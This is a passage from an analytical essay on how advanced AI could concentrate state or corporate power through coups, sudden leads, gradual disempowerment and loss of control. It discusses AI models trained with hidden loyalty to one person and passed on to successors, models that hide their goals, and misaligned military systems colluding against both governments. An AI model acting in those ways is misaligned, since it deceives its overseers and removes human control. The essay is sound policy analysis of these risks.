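He also saw that governments might miss the danger if a small project was secret from the start, or if companies and academics resisted the idea that their research was dangerous. Carrigan thought the whole passage politically naive, not least because it assumes that technology companies don't already have close ties to the national security agencies.

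The leading projects have been easier to find than Bostrom expected, because they need enormous data centres. But a government that finds a data centre may still not know what the model inside it can do. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and that when the paper came out they had no duty to disclose those models' capabilities. Bostrom's other prediction has not come true so far. Prominent scientists have been warning about superintelligence for years, but no Western government has nationalised a leading laboratory.

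### How likely is a sudden lead?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a guest contribution to Grace's post that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate. A small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and it usually earns more by selling the technology than by keeping it to itself. He estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. A reader objected that the team only needed to outmatch the world's armies, or could steal what it didn't make. Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold gain would still leave it smaller than those armies, and that governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let it rob them.

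Christiano's numbers are out of date, but this doesn't undermine his argument. The largest technology companies now spend on the scale of $100 billion a year, and a company spending that much would need only a 100-fold gain to reach the size that the team he described would reach with a 10,000-fold gain. He also described a quicker route, in which AI research suddenly becomes the most important resource and a company's share of the world's resources jumps from 0.01% to 90%. He thought this was unlikely, and dangerous mainly if it took the world by surprise.

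The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give another reason for doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that even when AI methods improve quickly, turning them into products and changing how organisations work can take decades. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings around them. This is a good answer to the fear that the state will suddenly depend on one company, because an army can't depend on a model it hasn't adopted. It is a weaker answer to the fear of a company that uses AI for its own research, because that requires no customers. But the company would still need materials, factories and tests on some government's territory to turn its designs into working weapons.

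The evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is speeding up AI research but has not yet replaced the researchers. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", but people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that took the system four to eight hours. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

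No company has visibly pulled far ahead of the others. Cotra's essay describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as having stayed within a few months of one another for a couple of years, and open-weight models are only months behind. If a feedback loop had already given one laboratory a runaway lead, these gaps should have widened, unless it was hiding its best model. Faster researchers also still have to wait for chips, because experiments use so much compute. A sudden lead therefore looks possible within a few years but is not yet under way, and a government that relies on public models to detect one may find out months late.

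### Would other states stop it?

Other states might intervene even if the company's own government didn't. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would sabotage any country that came close to dominating the world with AI. The rivals could start with spying and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. If every major power expects this, none has much reason to try for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The logic resembles Fearon's account of preventive war.

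Critics such as the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubt that the threat would work as reliably as nuclear deterrence. A better algorithm is harder to detect than a missile launch, so a state that judges its rivals by their data centres might attack a harmless project or overlook an efficient one. It also can't be sure how long an attack would delay a project whose developers had kept copies of the model elsewhere. Deterrence requires each side to know what will provoke an attack, and there is no agreement on how much progress would provoke one.

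Even if the threat of foreign sabotage works, it mainly protects governments from one another. If China stopped an American company from overpowering the American government, that government would owe its survival to China, much as Kuwait owed its survival to Britain in 1920. The threat would also do little to help citizens whose own leaders were using AI against them, unless those leaders threatened other countries too.

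### A coup without accomplices

People who plan a coup today need accomplices, and any of them might refuse or warn the government. In the earlier example, the plotters controlled two of the army's ten regiments and still had to convince the other eight that resistance was pointless. Forethought describes how AI that surpassed the best human experts could make this cooperation unnecessary.

A leader could openly insist on AI that obeys him alone. If robots replaced two of an army's ten regiments, he would no longer need supporters in those two, and if they replaced all ten, he would have no soldiers left to persuade. AI could also replace civil servants who might refuse his orders and workers who might strike. He might ask for the robots without planning a coup. For example, if war seemed close, a president might demand, as commander-in-chief, that new military robots follow presidential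 orders. The designers might also tell the robots to obey the law but, in their hurry, never settle which comes first. The robots would then carry out some illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused.

AI systems with a hidden loyalty could let someone stage a coup without recruiting people, even in secret. The chief executive of an AI company who had replaced most of his engineers with obedient AI systems could have them make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and an army might eventually buy one of them. The officers who installed it would be helping the coup without knowing it. Researchers have already trained models that hide their goals, but the deception is still crude and easy to discover. Forethought worries that this will change if one company gets so far ahead that no outside auditor can understand its models.

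A plotter with exclusive access to a superior AI would not need to hire weapons designers, hackers, political strategists or other experts, any of whom might alert the press. Forethought calculates that by 2030 an AI company could run between one billion and ten billion copies of a system as capable as a person, if such a system needed no more computation than a human brain. That is a big assumption, but even a thousandth of the lower figure would be a million experts. The plotter could use them to build weapons in secret or to take over the army's existing machines. Only part of the army would have to be automated, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when nobody else intervened.

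Company executives are the most likely people to create a hidden loyalty in an AI system, but presidents and generals may be just as dangerous. They already have legal authority over the army, and they can demand the best AI on grounds of national security. A government might also merge the leading AI projects into a single national one to protect them from spies. This could give the national project a lead of many years and leave nobody outside it with the expertise to check it. Nationalisation would show that the government had leverage over the companies, but it could also make it easier for a few people in the government to take power from the rest. If the president were one of them, the country would still have the same leader, but the courts, the legislature and the voters would have lost control.

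An automated army has no officers who might overthrow a dictator, but he would have to trust whoever trained the machines, so automation may not solve the guardianship dilemma.

This depends on armies letting fully autonomous systems do most of the fighting, and armies are usually cautious about weapons that might turn on them. Forethought expects competition between countries to overcome this caution, but also thinks precautions could make the risk very low. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no single person can command enough of it to stage a coup. Independent groups could search models for hidden loyalties, perhaps with the help of AI.

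Developers could train AI to refuse to take part in a coup, but commanders want weapons that reliably obey. After the appeals court's ruling against Anthropic, the government might accuse a supplier of manipulating its model if the model refused illegal orders. If the AI decides for itself which orders are legal, the government has to trust its judgement in a constitutional crisis, when even judges may disagree.

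### When the state stops needing its people

A state could also stop serving its people without any coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments look after their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and staff offices. Even a dictator needs human police, who may refuse to shoot at a crowd that includes their relatives. If AI filled all these roles, governments would no longer need citizens for them, and Kulveit and colleagues think elections alone would give governments much less reason to look after their people.

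Suppose a government collects 30 units of tax a year, 25 from workers and five from companies. A general strike threatens most of its income. Now suppose AI does most of the work, and the government collects 50 units, five from workers and 45 from companies that own AI. The government is richer, and a strike threatens only a tenth of its income. But the companies now pay 90% of its taxes, so they may gain the leverage that workers have lost. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) warns that AI companies could carry out the equivalent of a national strike by denying a country access to the systems it depends on.

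Carvalho also thinks that once production and military power no longer depended on population size, economic and political elites would have reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a universal basic income. He presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. His argument is the reverse of Andreski's argument that rulers gave rights to the people they needed as soldiers.

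The closest existing comparison is with rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their people's work. Their governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and often give citizens little say. People in such states can be well off and still have no power. Many citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live comfortably, so *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) is wrong to list them with Venezuela as countries where most people live in abject poverty. Norway is a serious problem for the comparison, because it earns a great deal from oil and is one of the world's most democratic countries. This is probably because its democratic institutions were already strong when the oil was found. Existing democracies might therefore survive AI wealth better than the Gulf monarchies suggest, although Norway still needs its people to work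 and pay taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative version, people might enjoy low crime, efficient services and rising incomes while steadily losing influence over the government. In the absolute version, the state no longer protects even their basic freedoms, and they may be unable to afford land or energy because AI systems can use them more profitably.

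Attempts to solve one part of the problem can make another worse. If AI takes people's jobs, the government can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But people who used to pay taxes would then depend on the government, which could threaten to cut off their income. Countries that limited AI to protect their citizens' influence might also fall behind countries that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the most powerful economies could be those whose people have the least power, and they see limits on AI mostly as a way to gain time.

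### Has control changed hands?

If ministers choose the policies and AI carries them out, the government has kept control and gained power over its citizens, as in the Northmark example. But if ministers approve whatever their AI systems draft because they can neither understand the drafts nor do without them, they have lost control, even though no rival has replaced them.

A government may lose control without anyone else gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control simply because AI disrupts what they were doing, even if the AI pursues no goal of its own. Chin and colleagues add that whether there is control depends on whose control is meant and at what level. A finance minister who can't follow how software assesses a particular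 company has lost control of that assessment, but may still be able to double the tax rate.

*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares automated government to an empire in which the ruler keeps the throne while the secretariat decides what he sees and signs. It cites Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically sent debt notices to welfare recipients and left them to prove the notices wrong. The paper argues that automation hid the harm from ministers for much longer than if officials had handled all the complaints. Robodebt used a crude calculation rather than AI, and ministers could have asked more questions, so it is at best a small-scale warning. The scheme also ended after legal challenges. The government admitted that the method was unlawful and repaid the money, and a royal commission investigated.

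Robodebt suggests a practical test of control, whether people who want to reverse a decision can get it reversed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and any realistic way to regain it, so depending on a machine isn't enough by itself. A government that had dismissed the officials who knew how to run its tax system by hand would be closer to failing this test than one that had kept them.

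In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) thinks people would resist long before that point. He objects that accounts like Kulveit's include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out strikes, political movements and other opposition that might slow or reverse the process. He expects serious conflict over AI to begin before the most advanced systems arrive, because people react to what they think is coming.

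Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Neither side can show how strong the opposition would be. But timing matters for citizens as it does for a government facing a growing rival. A strike or a refusal to serve has most effect while workers and soldiers are still hard to replace, so people who wait until they have lost their influence may have few ways left to resist.

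### Selling the best models to everyone

If the danger comes from one group having AI that nobody else has, an obvious remedy is to give others access. Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants to buy it. If buyers could run the model on their own chips, the company would lose its advantage, as the laboratory in the earlier example did when it published its method.

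Buying access may not achieve this, because most customers use a model on computers the company owns or rents, and the company can close their accounts. Customers also might not learn how to build the next model. And if the model had a hidden loyalty, selling it would spread that loyalty to every ministry and army that bought it. Cotra therefore also wants companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing this. Independent inspectors would need enough expertise and access to the best models to verify both rules.

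Cotra recognises that if several companies are kept equally capable, the close race leaves them less time to make their systems safe, which raises the chance that people lose control to the AI itself. Having several suppliers also helps less if they all train their systems in similar ways. She mentions that misaligned American and Chinese military systems might cooperate against both governments, even if the systems had different goals. Competition policy, which Carvalho considers a critical tool against concentrated power, could therefore reduce the danger from a dominant company while increasing the danger from AI.

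The other drawback is misuse, because a model that can design weapons or break into military networks would also be available to criminals and hostile states. A company could remove the most dangerous abilities from the version it sells, but then it alone would have the abilities most useful for seizing power. A rule that covered every internal model would also discourage companies from developing models they thought too dangerous to sell, which might be an advantage, but only in countries that enforced the rule.

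Forethought proposes sharing the strongest AI systems with several independent institutions but not with the general public. In a democracy, the institutions might include the legislature, the courts, auditors and competing companies. If a president's advisers used AI to find a legal pretext for a coup, judges could use an equally good system to examine it. Sharing the systems this way makes misuse less likely than open sale would, and makes it harder for one leader to gain an exclusive advantage. But the institutions have to be independent in practice, which they aren't if the president appoints all their heads or a single company can switch off all their systems. Foreign governments would also have no reason to feel safer, since the country could still use its AI against them.

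Wider access does less to prevent gradual disempowerment and may speed it up, because every employer and government office that gets a capable AI can use it to replace people. An excellent AI adviser would help a citizen understand a new law or challenge a tax bill. But the government still wouldn't need her work or her taxes, and it would have better AI advisers than hers.
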